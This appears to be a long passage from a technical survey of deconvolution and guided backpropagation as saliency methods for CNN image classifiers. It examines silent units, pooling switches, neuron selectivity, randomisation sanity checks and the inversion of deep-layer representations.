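Switches help because the maximum of a pooling region is usually an active unit. In a sparse layer, however, many regions have no active units. For example, if the sums in a 2 by 2 region are −3, −0.5, −2 and −1 before the ReLU, all four become zero after it. They tie for the maximum, but the switch must still record one of them.

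Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, explains that automatic differentiation libraries settle such ties by choosing the first tied position, which here is the top left. Another valid rule would give each tied position an equal share. Boustany studied how these choices affect training, not pictures. The choice doesn't affect the gradient in this region, because the ReLU mask blocks the signal at whichever silent unit receives it. Deconvolution has no such mask, so the signal continues downwards from an arbitrary position. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, where each map is 14 by 14 for a 224 by 224 pixel image, a shift of one position corresponds to about 16 pixels in the image.

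How often this happens depends on density. For independent units, the share of empty regions of $T$ units is again $(1-\text{density})^T$.

| Density | Empty 2 by 2 regions | Empty 3 by 3 regions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 24% | 4% |
| 10% | 66% | 39% |

*Adaptive Signal Variances* (2020) derives the formula for the 50% row, $2^{-T}$, in its analysis of how to initialise networks. Zeiler and Fergus used a network that pools over 3 by 3 regions, which makes empty regions rarer.

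Real zeros clump together, though. Shomron and Weiser (2018) measured this in *Spatial Correlation and Value Prediction in Convolutional Neural Networks* by dividing the feature maps of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 into windows. On average, 66% of all zeros lay in all-zero 2 by 2 windows, and 47% lay in all-zero 3 by 3 windows. (The 66% matches the figure in the table only by coincidence.) If each activation independently had a 50% chance of being zero, the shares would be 12.5% and 0.4%.

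Clumping makes tied switches more common. In a layer with 50% zeros, if two thirds of those zeros lie in empty 2 by 2 windows, a third of all windows are empty, compared with 6% if the zeros were independent. In a layer with 90% zeros, clumping can raise the share of empty windows from 66% to at most 90%, since it can't exceed the share of zeros. Shomron and Weiser also found more clumping in deeper layers, though they don't publish figures for each layer.

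The order of pooling and ReLU changes where the signal goes. *MorphoActivation* (2022) notes that pooling usually comes after the activation function, and its algebra implies that the forward result is the same either way, but the switches can differ. If pooling comes first, the switch in the example records the second position, because −0.5 is the largest of the four sums. This removes the tie that made the recorded position arbitrary, and the switch now marks where the region came closest to responding. But the ReLU still turns −0.5 into zero, and deconvolution still sends positive signal back through the silent unit.

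Silent units also limit an approximation by Nie and colleagues, who argue that deconvolution with max pooling behaves much like guided backpropagation because pooling very probably selects a unit if and only if it is active. They acknowledge exceptions in both directions and suggest that these might explain the odd textures in deconvolution pictures. If units are independent and pooling regions are 2 by 2, only 6% of switches point to silent units at 50% density, although pooling passes over about half of the active units. At 10% density, pooling selects 86% of the active units, but 66% of switches point to silent ones. The approximation therefore suits a random network, in which about half the units are active, much better than the sparse deep layers of a trained one.

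### Paths through several layers

The signal that deconvolution passes through silent units builds up with depth. A path is a chain of connected units, one in each layer, from a pixel up to the chosen unit. The gradient is the sum over all paths of the product of each path's weights, except that a path with any silent unit contributes zero. Deconvolution counts a path if the descending signal is positive at every unit along it, whether or not those units were active.

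If each layer has density $d$ and units are active independently, the share of paths through $L$ layers that pass only through active units is $d^L$. At 30% density, that is 30% for one layer, 9% for two and 0.24% for five. If the sign of the descending signal is also unrelated to activity, the same share applies to the paths that deconvolution uses, so over five layers only about one in 400 of them passes only through active units. With the measured densities of VGG-16's last five convolutional layers, and ignoring pooling, the share would be about one in 8,000.

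The share of wholly active paths should be higher in real networks, because activity in one layer is correlated with activity in the next. A unit is usually active because units below it are active. Activity also clusters in space, because objects occupy particular parts of an image. Suppose that no units are active in one half of the image and 60% are active in the other. The average density is still 30%, but if paths stay within their own half, the share of wholly active paths is $0.5 \times 0.6^5$, or 3.9%, which is 16 times higher than under independence. This share can never exceed the density of the sparsest layer, here 30%. Correlation therefore worsens the problem of tied switches by making them more common, but eases the problem of silent units by making wholly active paths less rare.

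Counting paths also gives each one equal weight, although some carry far more signal than others. Samek and colleagues point out that deconvolution doesn't normalise its signal from layer to layer, so a few large values may largely determine the final picture. Those values could lie on active paths or on silent ones.

It is better to measure the signal directly. At any layer, the share of deconvolution's signal that passes through silent units is

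$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{z\le 0}\max(R,0)}{\sum \max(R,0)},$$

where the lower sum runs over all the layer's units. In the four-unit network, $\rho$ is 2/3. If $\rho$ is zero in every layer, deconvolution and guided backpropagation give identical pictures. Under independence and without pooling, $\rho$ would on average equal the layer's activation sparsity, so a much lower value would mean that the signal favours active units.

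### When the chosen unit is silent

If the chosen unit is silent, the deconvolution has nothing to project and the picture is blank, which is the correct result for a unit that detected nothing.

Code built on automatic differentiation can hide this because it usually starts with a signal of 1 instead of the activation. For hidden unit 3 in the example, which is silent, the gradient is then (0, 0), but deconvolution gives (−1, 1). In an image network, deconvolution would similarly produce a picture of a pattern that the unit didn't detect in the photograph. Zeiler and Fergus avoided the problem by projecting only each map's strongest activations. Someone who chooses a unit before choosing a photograph will encounter it often, because a typical unit in VGG-16's last convolutional layer is silent for about 93% of photographs.

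Averaging doesn't get around this. If a unit is silent for 93% of 1,000 photographs, only 70 of them contribute to its average picture. The same happens when someone averages over the units of a layer for one photograph, and the strongest activations then dominate because each picture scales with its activation. A rough measure of how many units an average really rests on is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},$$

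where $a_i$ are the activations. If 100 units have activations of 10, 2, 1, 1 and 96 zeros, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 196/106, or about 1.8. The average nominally covers 100 units, but it is mostly a picture of one.

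## Does the picture depend on the unit it claims to explain?

Deconvolution starts from the chosen unit and the switches recorded while the network processed the photograph. If the picture explains the unit, choosing a different unit for the same photograph and switches should change the picture. The extent of that change is the method's *neuron selectivity*. In deep layers it is often very low, and most of the reasons have little to do with silent units.

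The usual way of choosing photographs makes it hard to tell whether a picture depends on the unit. Zeiler and Fergus showed each unit only with the photographs that activated it most, so a unit that responds to dog faces was paired with photographs of dogs. Its picture showed a dog's face, but a method that ignored the unit and redrew the photograph would have shown one too.

### Eight ways to run a network backwards

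In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) separated the two influences. They use *bottleneck information* to mean everything a backward method takes from the forward run, namely the switches and the ReLU mask (the record of which units were active).

They built eight backward methods by combining two rules for pooling layers with four rules for ReLUs. The pooling rules send the signal either to the position stored in the switch or to the centre of the region. The ReLU rules differ in whether they use the mask and whether they drop negative signals.

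| Uses the mask | Drops negative signals | Name when combined with switches |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | none |
| yes | no | gradient saliency |
| no | yes | deconvolution |
| yes | yes | guided backpropagation (they call their version DeSaliNet) |

They tried all eight on a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active unit after the last pooling layer. Object edges appeared only in the four versions that drop negative signals. The mask made the pictures much sharper, while switches helped only slightly. Guided backpropagation without switches arguably produced crisper pictures than deconvolution with them.

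This result comes from one fossil judged by eye, but it agrees with what Springenberg and colleagues saw. It also gives a reason to distrust sharp edges. Gradient saliency is the only one of the eight methods that computes something with a clear meaning, the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel, and its picture was fuzzy. The sharp edges came from the backward ReLU, which has no such justification.

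### Swapping the unit

Mahendran and Vedaldi then ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept its switches and masks fixed. They started the backward pass from the most active unit, then from another unit picked at random, then from a random non-negative mixture of all the units in the layer. With deconvolution, guided backpropagation and gradient saliency, the three pictures barely differed, especially in the deepest layer, which holds the class scores. They concluded that the bottleneck information mostly determines the picture, and that these methods characterise individual deep units poorly.

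The pictures from the last pooling layer looked localised, but any picture of a unit there must stay inside the patch of the image that can affect it. When Mahendran and Vedaldi brightened the faint pixels, the picture filled the whole patch. The picture fades towards the edges of the patch, but a similar fade appeared with random weights, so it reflects the architecture and not what the unit has learned.

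To measure how much of the photograph the bottleneck information contains, they also trained networks to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's output, and gave some of these networks switches, masks or both. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone. With both, it was 46% lower than with masks alone and 15% lower than with switches alone. The switches, which deconvolution uses, therefore contain more information about the photograph than the masks, which it doesn't use. The comparison doesn't include a network with neither, so it can't show how much the bottleneck information adds to what can be reconstructed from the output alone.

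Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a known property of the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). If you replace the amplitudes with random numbers but keep the phases, the edges of the original image survive. Switches similarly record where units responded, and the backward ReLU keeps the signal's sign consistent with the forward activations, but neither records how strongly the units responded. A picture can therefore have recognisable edges almost regardless of the signal it was produced from.

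They did not quantify the swap test, and they show it for few images. Their test of whether the pictures locate the main object is much larger, using 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had marked the foreground object. For each photograph, they produced a picture of the most active class unit and gave it to GrabCut, a program that cuts out an object from a rough indication of where it is. They scored the results by mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the cut-out and the true object divided by the total area they cover together, as a percentage.

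| Map given to GrabCut | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 57.07 | 56.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.57 | 56.25 |
| Deconvolution | 48.26 | 48.16 |
| Fixed blob in the centre | 46.27 | 46.27 |

Deconvolution was barely better than a blob that does not depend on the network or the photograph. On another measure, the share of pixels classified correctly, it was worse, scoring 75.9% on AlexNet against 79.0% for the blob.

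The VGG-16 column also gives the best available estimate of how much harm silent units do. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ there only in the ReLU mask, so letting signal through silent units made deconvolution about eight points worse at finding the object. But guided backpropagation did no better at telling one unit from another.

### Why unrelated units give similar pictures

For networks with random weights, Nie and colleagues can explain why the choice of unit hardly matters. Their simplest network has one layer of filters $w_i$, a ReLU, and a layer of class scores. Let $y_j$ be the image patch at position $j$, and $V_{ij,k}$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at that position to class score $k$. Guided backpropagation then draws at position $j$

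$$\sum_i \max(V_{ij,k},0)\; w_i\,[w_i\cdot y_j>0].$$

The chosen class $k$ appears only in $V$. With many filters, this sum approaches the number of filters times the product of two averages. If all weights come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, those averages are

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V,0)] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[w\,[w\cdot y_j>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

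The left-hand average is the same for every class, and the right-hand average is a rescaled copy of the patch. Every class score therefore produces the same picture, which is roughly the photograph.

This requires both the backward ReLU and the mask. Gradient saliency lacks the backward ReLU, so the average of $V$ is zero and the photograph cancels out, leaving noise. Deconvolution lacks the mask, so the average of $w$ is zero unless max pooling has the same effect as the mask.

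The backward ReLU also makes different units look more alike with every layer, as a short calculation shows. Take two class scores with unrelated random weights. The cosine similarity of their backward signals is about 0, where 1 would mean that the signals have the same direction. Once the backward ReLU removes the negative values, both signals contain only zeros and positive numbers, and their similarity rises to $1/\pi$, or 0.32. If the layers below are wide and also have random weights, each further backward ReLU turns a similarity of $\rho$ into

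$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)}{\pi}.$$

The similarity rises from 0.32 to 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next four layers, and reaches 0.87 after ten layers. Without the backward ReLU, it would stay near zero. The calculation doesn't involve silent units, and applying the ReLU mask wouldn't change the result, because both signals pass through the same mask. The exact figures don't apply to trained networks, whose weights aren't random, but they show that a picture can lose its dependence on the chosen unit without any unusual sparsity.

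Small filters matter too, because the averages dominate only when there are many filters relative to the size of each patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that for filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, thousands of filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Each unit in a fully connected network takes the whole image as input, so far more units are needed. Guided backpropagation produced only noise in such a network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the result was worse than in a convolutional network with 64 filters. In an untrained VGG-16, which has small filters and max pooling, deconvolution and guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

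### From random networks to trained ones

The argument is weaker for trained networks. Trained filters match only certain patterns, such as edges, so smooth patches of background drop out of the picture. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result partial image recovery. To explain why the class still doesn't matter, they compare the incoming weights of two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The two histograms are nearly identical, so they infer that the two units' pictures must be nearly identical too. But two units can have the same histogram and still connect to quite different features in the layer below. The inference holds only if enough paths contribute for these differences to average out, which we can't tell from a histogram.

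Their experiments are more persuasive. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked two class scores at random, made a picture for each score and measured the distance between the pictures. In both a trained and an untrained VGG-16, the distance was much larger for gradient saliency than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation. In the trained network, deconvolution was slightly more sensitive to the class than guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed considerably, but the other two hardly did.

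These results seem to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that gradient pictures also barely depend on the chosen unit. The two groups probably disagree because they compared the pictures differently. Gradient pictures are noisy, so two of them can differ at almost every pixel while their bright regions stay in the same place. They would look similar to a person, but the measured distance between them would be large. The distance was also large in the untrained network, whose class scores are meaningless. A large distance therefore isn't evidence that a picture contains information about the class, although a small distance is good evidence that it doesn't.

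Nie and colleagues also loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. As they included more trained convolutional layers, guided backpropagation filtered out more of the background. Once the trained weights reached the fifth block, the picture stayed almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Those layers turn features into class scores, so a picture that doesn't depend on them can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

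### Products of non-negative matrices

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same insensitivity to later layers in a family of methods that alter backpropagation, including deconvolution, and proved why it happens for some of them.

The proof covers methods such as one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides an output score among the units below, layer by layer. That version gives shares only to positive contributions, so each backward step multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose that matrix is

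$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and we start from two signals with nothing in common, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Steps | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After three steps, the starting signal hardly matters. In general, the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which has the form $c\gamma^{\top}$. Multiplying any signal $v$ by this matrix gives $c\,(\gamma^{\top}v)$. Since $\gamma^{\top}v$ is a single number, $v$ can only change the strength or sign of the picture, and normalising removes the strength.

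The results converge because a matrix without negative entries sends every non-negative signal to a positive mixture of its columns, so each multiplication confines the possible results to a narrower cone. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit, and it excludes limits that have a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they never have non-zero entries in the same row, so both exceptions require zeros. Sparsity therefore does not cause the convergence and could even slow it.

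To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from pairs of random signals and tracked their cosine similarity as they moved toward the input. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the similarity generally rose to at least 0.99 for methods that alter the backward-pass rules. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted.

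Methods that use the true gradient, such as integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, also avoid this problem because their matrices contain negative entries. Methods that only change the input and measure the output, such as covering parts of the image with a grey square, avoid it too.

The theorem doesn't apply to deconvolution or guided backpropagation, because their transposed filters contain negative weights and the backward ReLU makes each step non-linear. Sixt and colleagues describe these methods' failure as a different kind and refer to Nie and colleagues for the explanation.

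They also reject an earlier explanation by Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), who blamed insensitivity to the class on missing ReLU masks and switches. Guided backpropagation is evidence against that explanation, since it uses both and is still insensitive to the class. The segmentation scores show that missing masks cause a different problem, poor localisation.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such theories can only describe known behaviour, not predict anything new. That seems unfair given the DeepLIFT result. The paper proposes that these pictures show the input information the network used, not a score for each input. If so, a picture could be accurate and still fail to explain a particular unit.

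### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this concern into a test. They replace a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compare each new picture with the original. In a variation, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others trained. If the picture stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned in the randomised layers, so it can't help anyone debug the network.

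They ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. Gradient saliency passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map by weighting the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. Its pictures hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs of the scores changed almost immediately. The rank correlation with the original scores therefore fell to about zero when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, but stayed high when they took absolute values.

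Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about digits, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten zero as positive evidence. Someone could easily mistake that result for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues report results for guided backpropagation, not deconvolution, so the evidence against deconvolution comes from Nie and colleagues and from Sixt and colleagues. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept guided backpropagation's pictures identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the pictures depend on the early layers but still not on the last one.

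### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomization test ranks explanation methods differently from another reasonable test. In the other test, they replaced the 30 regions of a photograph that an explanation scored highest with blurred copies, one by one, and measured how far the prediction fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than gradient saliency on this test, although they do worse on the randomization test.

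One reason is that the randomisation test rewards noise. Adebayo and colleagues compare pictures partly with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both pictures are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would pass easily. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, so gradient saliency's good result may be partly undeserved.

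Another reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. The layers below still produce the same activations, and the large ones tend to dominate the results in later layers. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equal numbers of large and small activations, and the large ones are at least ten times as big. If the large activations together make a positive contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute more is at most about 3%. Also, if the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random. A correct explanation should therefore leave the grass blank in both cases.

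ResNets complicate the randomisation test further because their shortcut connections carry the signal around a randomised layer. In ResNet-34, randomising one such layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

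This defence works better for guided backpropagation than for deconvolution, because it relies on the explanation staying blank where the lower layers don't respond, and deconvolution drops the masks that record this. It also applies only partly to the swap test, which doesn't change the trained network. Correct pictures of two class scores should overlap somewhat because both scores draw on the same activations, but that doesn't explain why a random mixture of all the units gives almost the same picture as one unit.

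Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the sanity checks. An ImageNet photograph usually contains one central object, so a saliency method may highlight that object for both a trained and a random network, and for the trained network this may be correct. They therefore made images with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one object determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on this task, but both objects for a random one. Gradient saliency did the same, so both methods passed.

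The result is based on example pictures, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. It doesn't show that the method can distinguish between units in the same network. In a similar experiment with digits and shapes, Yona and Greenfeld trained a separate network to recognise each. A stronger test would be to train one network to recognise both, then compare the pictures produced for its digit units and its shape units from the same image.

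Researchers still use randomisation tests in 2026, and the results depend heavily on details such as the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) builds explanations into an image classifier. After full randomisation, the top 10% of patches in its own maps had only a 10.9% overlap with those in the originals, about what chance would give, and the rank correlation of the patches was negative. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure, but smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost automatically.

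*Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces SSIM with rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions because of the criticism from Binder and colleagues. This doesn't remove the bias towards noise, since two noisy maps also have a low rank correlation. However, the paper also compares the maps after every layer has lost its trained weights, so no lower layers are left unchanged. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic.

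*GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomises all the weights of a weather model at once, using five random seeds. Integrated gradients did fairly well, despite its reputation for failing such tests.

In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, SmoothGrad's maps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals after the classifier and the last block of features were randomized. The correlation fell to 0.32 when the next blocks were randomized too, and to 0.26 for a fully random network. The paper concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the map, but if image structure alone were responsible, the correlation should have stayed high. The map more likely depends on the middle layers and hardly at all on the top ones, as Nie and colleagues found for guided backpropagation.

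### How to tell the causes apart

Sparsity is probably not the main reason deconvolution pictures of different units look alike. Guided backpropagation blocks every silent unit, but its pictures also look alike. Deconvolution also produces similar pictures in untrained networks, where only about half of the units are silent. The backward ReLU and the fixed switches are enough to explain the similarity in both cases.

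Sparsity can still make the problem worse in two ways. First, the arbitrary switches in empty pooling regions are the same whichever unit is being explained, so they add material to each picture that is unrelated to its unit. Second, sparsity also affects methods that use the mask. If only 7% of the units in a layer are active, the signal for every unit above has to pass through that same 7%, so even correct pictures will resemble one another.

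The evidence so far doesn't show how large these effects are, because zeros usually become more common with depth. A difference between layer 3 and layer 5 could come from the depth itself or from the additional zeros. Separating the two would take an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed.

One part of it needs no retraining. Let $z$ again be the input to a ReLU and $R$ the signal coming down to it, and pass on

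$$\max(R,0)\,\big([z>0]+\lambda\,[z\le 0]\big).$$

This rule is guided backpropagation at $\lambda=0$ and deconvolution at $\lambda=1$, and values in between let through part of the signal at silent units. Replacing $\max(R,0)$ with $R$ removes the backward ReLU and gives gradient saliency at $\lambda=0$. The other part is to train several networks with the same architecture but different penalties on activity, so that they have the same depth and similar accuracy but different fractions of zero activations.

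The comparison also needs a score that noise can't win. Choose two active units $u$ and $v$ at the same position in the same layer, so that both depend on the same patch of the image. Let $P_u$ and $P_v$ be their pictures, and let $O_u$ be a map of how far the activation of $u$ falls when a grey square covers each part of the photograph. The score is then

$$s = \mathrm{corr}(P_u,O_u)-\mathrm{corr}(P_v,O_u).$$

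A picture scores well only if it predicts its own unit's behaviour better than the other unit's picture does. Noise scores about zero on average, and so does a method that draws the same picture for every unit. It would be sensible to leave out pairs of units whose grey-square maps are nearly identical, because no method could tell them apart.

If silent units cause the problem, the score should fall as $\lambda$ rises, and fall further in the sparser networks. If the backward ReLU causes it, the score should already be low at $\lambda=0$ and improve when negative signals pass through. If all the methods score badly, including gradient saliency, the cause is probably the switches and masks that all units share.

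## Is the information missing from deep layers, or does deconvolution fail to read it?

Deep layers do lose information about the image, but they keep far more of it than a deconvolution shows. Researchers have recovered recognisable photographs by inverting a whole layer at once, even when most of its units were inactive.

The comparison puts deconvolution at a slight disadvantage because it starts from only one unit. But deconvolution also uses the switches from the layers below, whereas the inversion methods in this section use only the activations of the chosen layer.

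### Searching for an image that fits

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treated inversion as a search. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the activations that an image $x$ produces in the chosen layer, and $\Phi_0$ the activations that the original photograph produced. The program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent. In simplified form, it minimises

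$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi_0\rVert^2}+\lambda_\alpha R_\alpha(x)+\lambda_V R_V(x).$$

The first term measures how badly the activations match. The other two form an *image prior*, a general expectation of what photographs look like. $R_\alpha$ adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, which keeps them within a normal range. $R_V$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

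$$R_V(x)=\sum_{i,j}\big[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\big].$$

The search needs a prior because many images produce nearly the same activations in a deep layer, and most of them look nothing like a photograph. For the last layer of AlexNet, reducing the weight on smoothness a hundredfold made the activations match more closely, but the resulting image barely resembled anything natural.

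Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs. The next table shows the mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs.

| Part of the network | Mismatch | Recovered image |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional block | 10–22% | Almost the original photograph |
| Remaining convolutional blocks | 12–26% | Faithful, but increasingly fuzzy |
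| First two fully connected layers | 16–19% | Similar parts, arranged differently |
| Class scores | 8.5% | A rough sketch with some of the same parts |

These percentages compare activations, not pixels, which is why the class scores can have the smallest mismatch and still give some of the least faithful images. The search has only 1,000 scores to match, so many different images will fit. For a photograph of a flamingo, it produced several copies of the bird and its parts at different positions and sizes, and the class scores still nearly matched.

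### Training a network to predict the image

The flamingo result suggests that the top layers lose track of where things are. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, found that they keep more of this information than the search had shown. For each layer of AlexNet, they trained a second network, a *decoder*, to turn the layer's activations back into the photograph. Training minimised the squared difference between the pixels of the prediction and those of the original. The best possible decoder under this rule outputs

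$$f(\varphi)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid \Phi(x)=\varphi\,],$$

which is the average of all natural images that produce the activations $\varphi$. Suppose that half of these images have a ball on the left and the other half have it on the right. The decoder should then draw a faint ball in both places. Blur therefore indicates what the activations leave undecided, as long as the decoder is good enough.

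Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs, but lost fine detail with depth. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. The decoder still recovered the colours and approximate positions of large objects, even from the class scores. The search produced sharper images from these top layers, but with the wrong colours and positions.

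The two methods give different results because they have different objectives. The search can stop at any plausible image whose activations roughly match, so the flamingo can end up almost anywhere. The decoder has to predict the original pixels, so its training rewards it for using even faint traces of position in the activations. The search did not recover those traces, which shows that even a method designed for inversion can understate how much information a layer holds.

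Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested which class scores contained the information. They kept only the five largest scores in one test and removed only those five in another. The reconstruction depended little on the top five and much more on the small scores of the other classes. A deconvolution of the predicted class starts from the largest score alone, so it discards most of this information.

### What the pattern of silent units contains

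To see how the layers store this information, Dosovitskiy and Brox altered the activations in two ways and passed them to the trained decoders. *Binarisation* gives every active unit the same value and leaves inactive units at zero. The shared value is chosen to preserve the length of the activation vector (the square root of the sum of squares), so (0, 3, 0, 4) becomes roughly (0, 3.5, 0, 3.5). Dropout sets a random half of the activations to zero and rescales the rest.

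Binarisation hardly changed the reconstructions from the first fully connected layer and made little difference to those from the second. Dropout degraded the reconstructions more, even though AlexNet had used dropout in those layers during training. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that virtually all the information about the image in the first fully connected layer lies in which units are active.

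This is strong evidence that the exact activation values matter little for reconstruction. The decoder was trained on ordinary activations and still worked without their exact sizes, and one trained on binarised activations would do at least as well. The dropout result is weaker evidence, because the decoder was never trained on activations with half the active units missing. Some of the extra error may come from that mismatch rather than from lost information.

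The sizes of the activations still matter somewhat, though. In a third test, Dosovitskiy and Brox removed half of the active units before binarising the rest. Removing a random half made the reconstructions from the fully connected layers much worse, while removing the weakest half made them only slightly worse. They suggest that the size of an activation may indicate how important its unit is. In their summary, they extend the finding about patterns to "higher layers" in general, but the clear results come from the two fully connected layers.

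Using ReLUs also doesn't automatically produce the binary code. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained *autoencoders*, in which the lower network and the decoder learn together to reproduce the image, and these were very sensitive to binarisation. They attribute the code to classification training combined with dropout, but we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes.

A rough calculation shows how much a mostly silent layer can hold. If a unit is active for a share $d$ of images, knowing whether it is active provides at most

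$$H(d)=-d\log_2 d-(1-d)\log_2(1-d)$$

bits of information. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, $d$ averages 6.8%, which gives 0.36 bits per unit. With 100,352 units, the pattern could hold up to about 36,000 bits before we even look at the activation values. The real amount is smaller, because nearby units tend to be silent together and some units are silent more often than others. Learning that one particular unit is silent provides only about 0.1 bits, compared with 3.9 for an active unit. But there are so many silent units that they account for about a quarter of the total.

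### Why a transposed filter can't use a zero

A decoder can learn what a unit's zero activation indicates about the input. But in a transposed convolution, a unit with zero activation adds nothing to the resulting image, because zero multiplied by any weight is zero.

A single-pixel image shows the difference. Suppose the pixel is either bright (1) or dark (−1), with 0 as mid-grey, and the layer has one unit with activation $a=\max(x,0)$. The transposed filter has a weight of 1 and returns $a$, so it shows a dark pixel as mid-grey. A decoder trained on many such images would learn to return $2a-1$, which recovers both pixel values.

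| Pixel | Activation | Transposed filter | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The activation fully determines the pixel, so no information is missing. The transposed filter still draws the dark pixel as mid-grey. The trained decoder gets it right because its constant term, −1, is the pixel's usual value when the activation is zero. If dark pixels were −1 or −0.5 equally often, the decoder would return −0.75 for both, because a zero activation would show that the pixel was dark but not which value it had.

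A second unit with activation $\max(-x,0)$ would let transposed filters recover both pixels, so deconvolution loses the information in a unit's zero activation unless an active unit also encodes it.

Transposed filters can be useful. The decoders that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained consist largely of very similar operations, which place each value in the corner of a 2 by 2 block of zeros and then apply a filter. But those filters were trained to reconstruct images, and the decoder receives the whole layer. Deconvolution reuses the classifier's filters, adds no constants and treats the layer's other units the same whether they were silent or strongly active.

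### Depth, training and layer size

Passing an image through many layers needn't destroy much of its information. In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained decoders to reconstruct images from VGG-16's layers, once with the network's usual trained weights and once with random ones. The reconstruction error rose steeply with depth in the trained network but only slowly in the random one. Training for classification therefore makes the image harder to recover, presumably because the network discards details that don't help it tell classes apart.

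This comparison can't show how much silent units contribute, because the trained network also has far more of them in its deep layers. The effect also varies between networks. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, He and colleagues found very little difference between random and trained weights.

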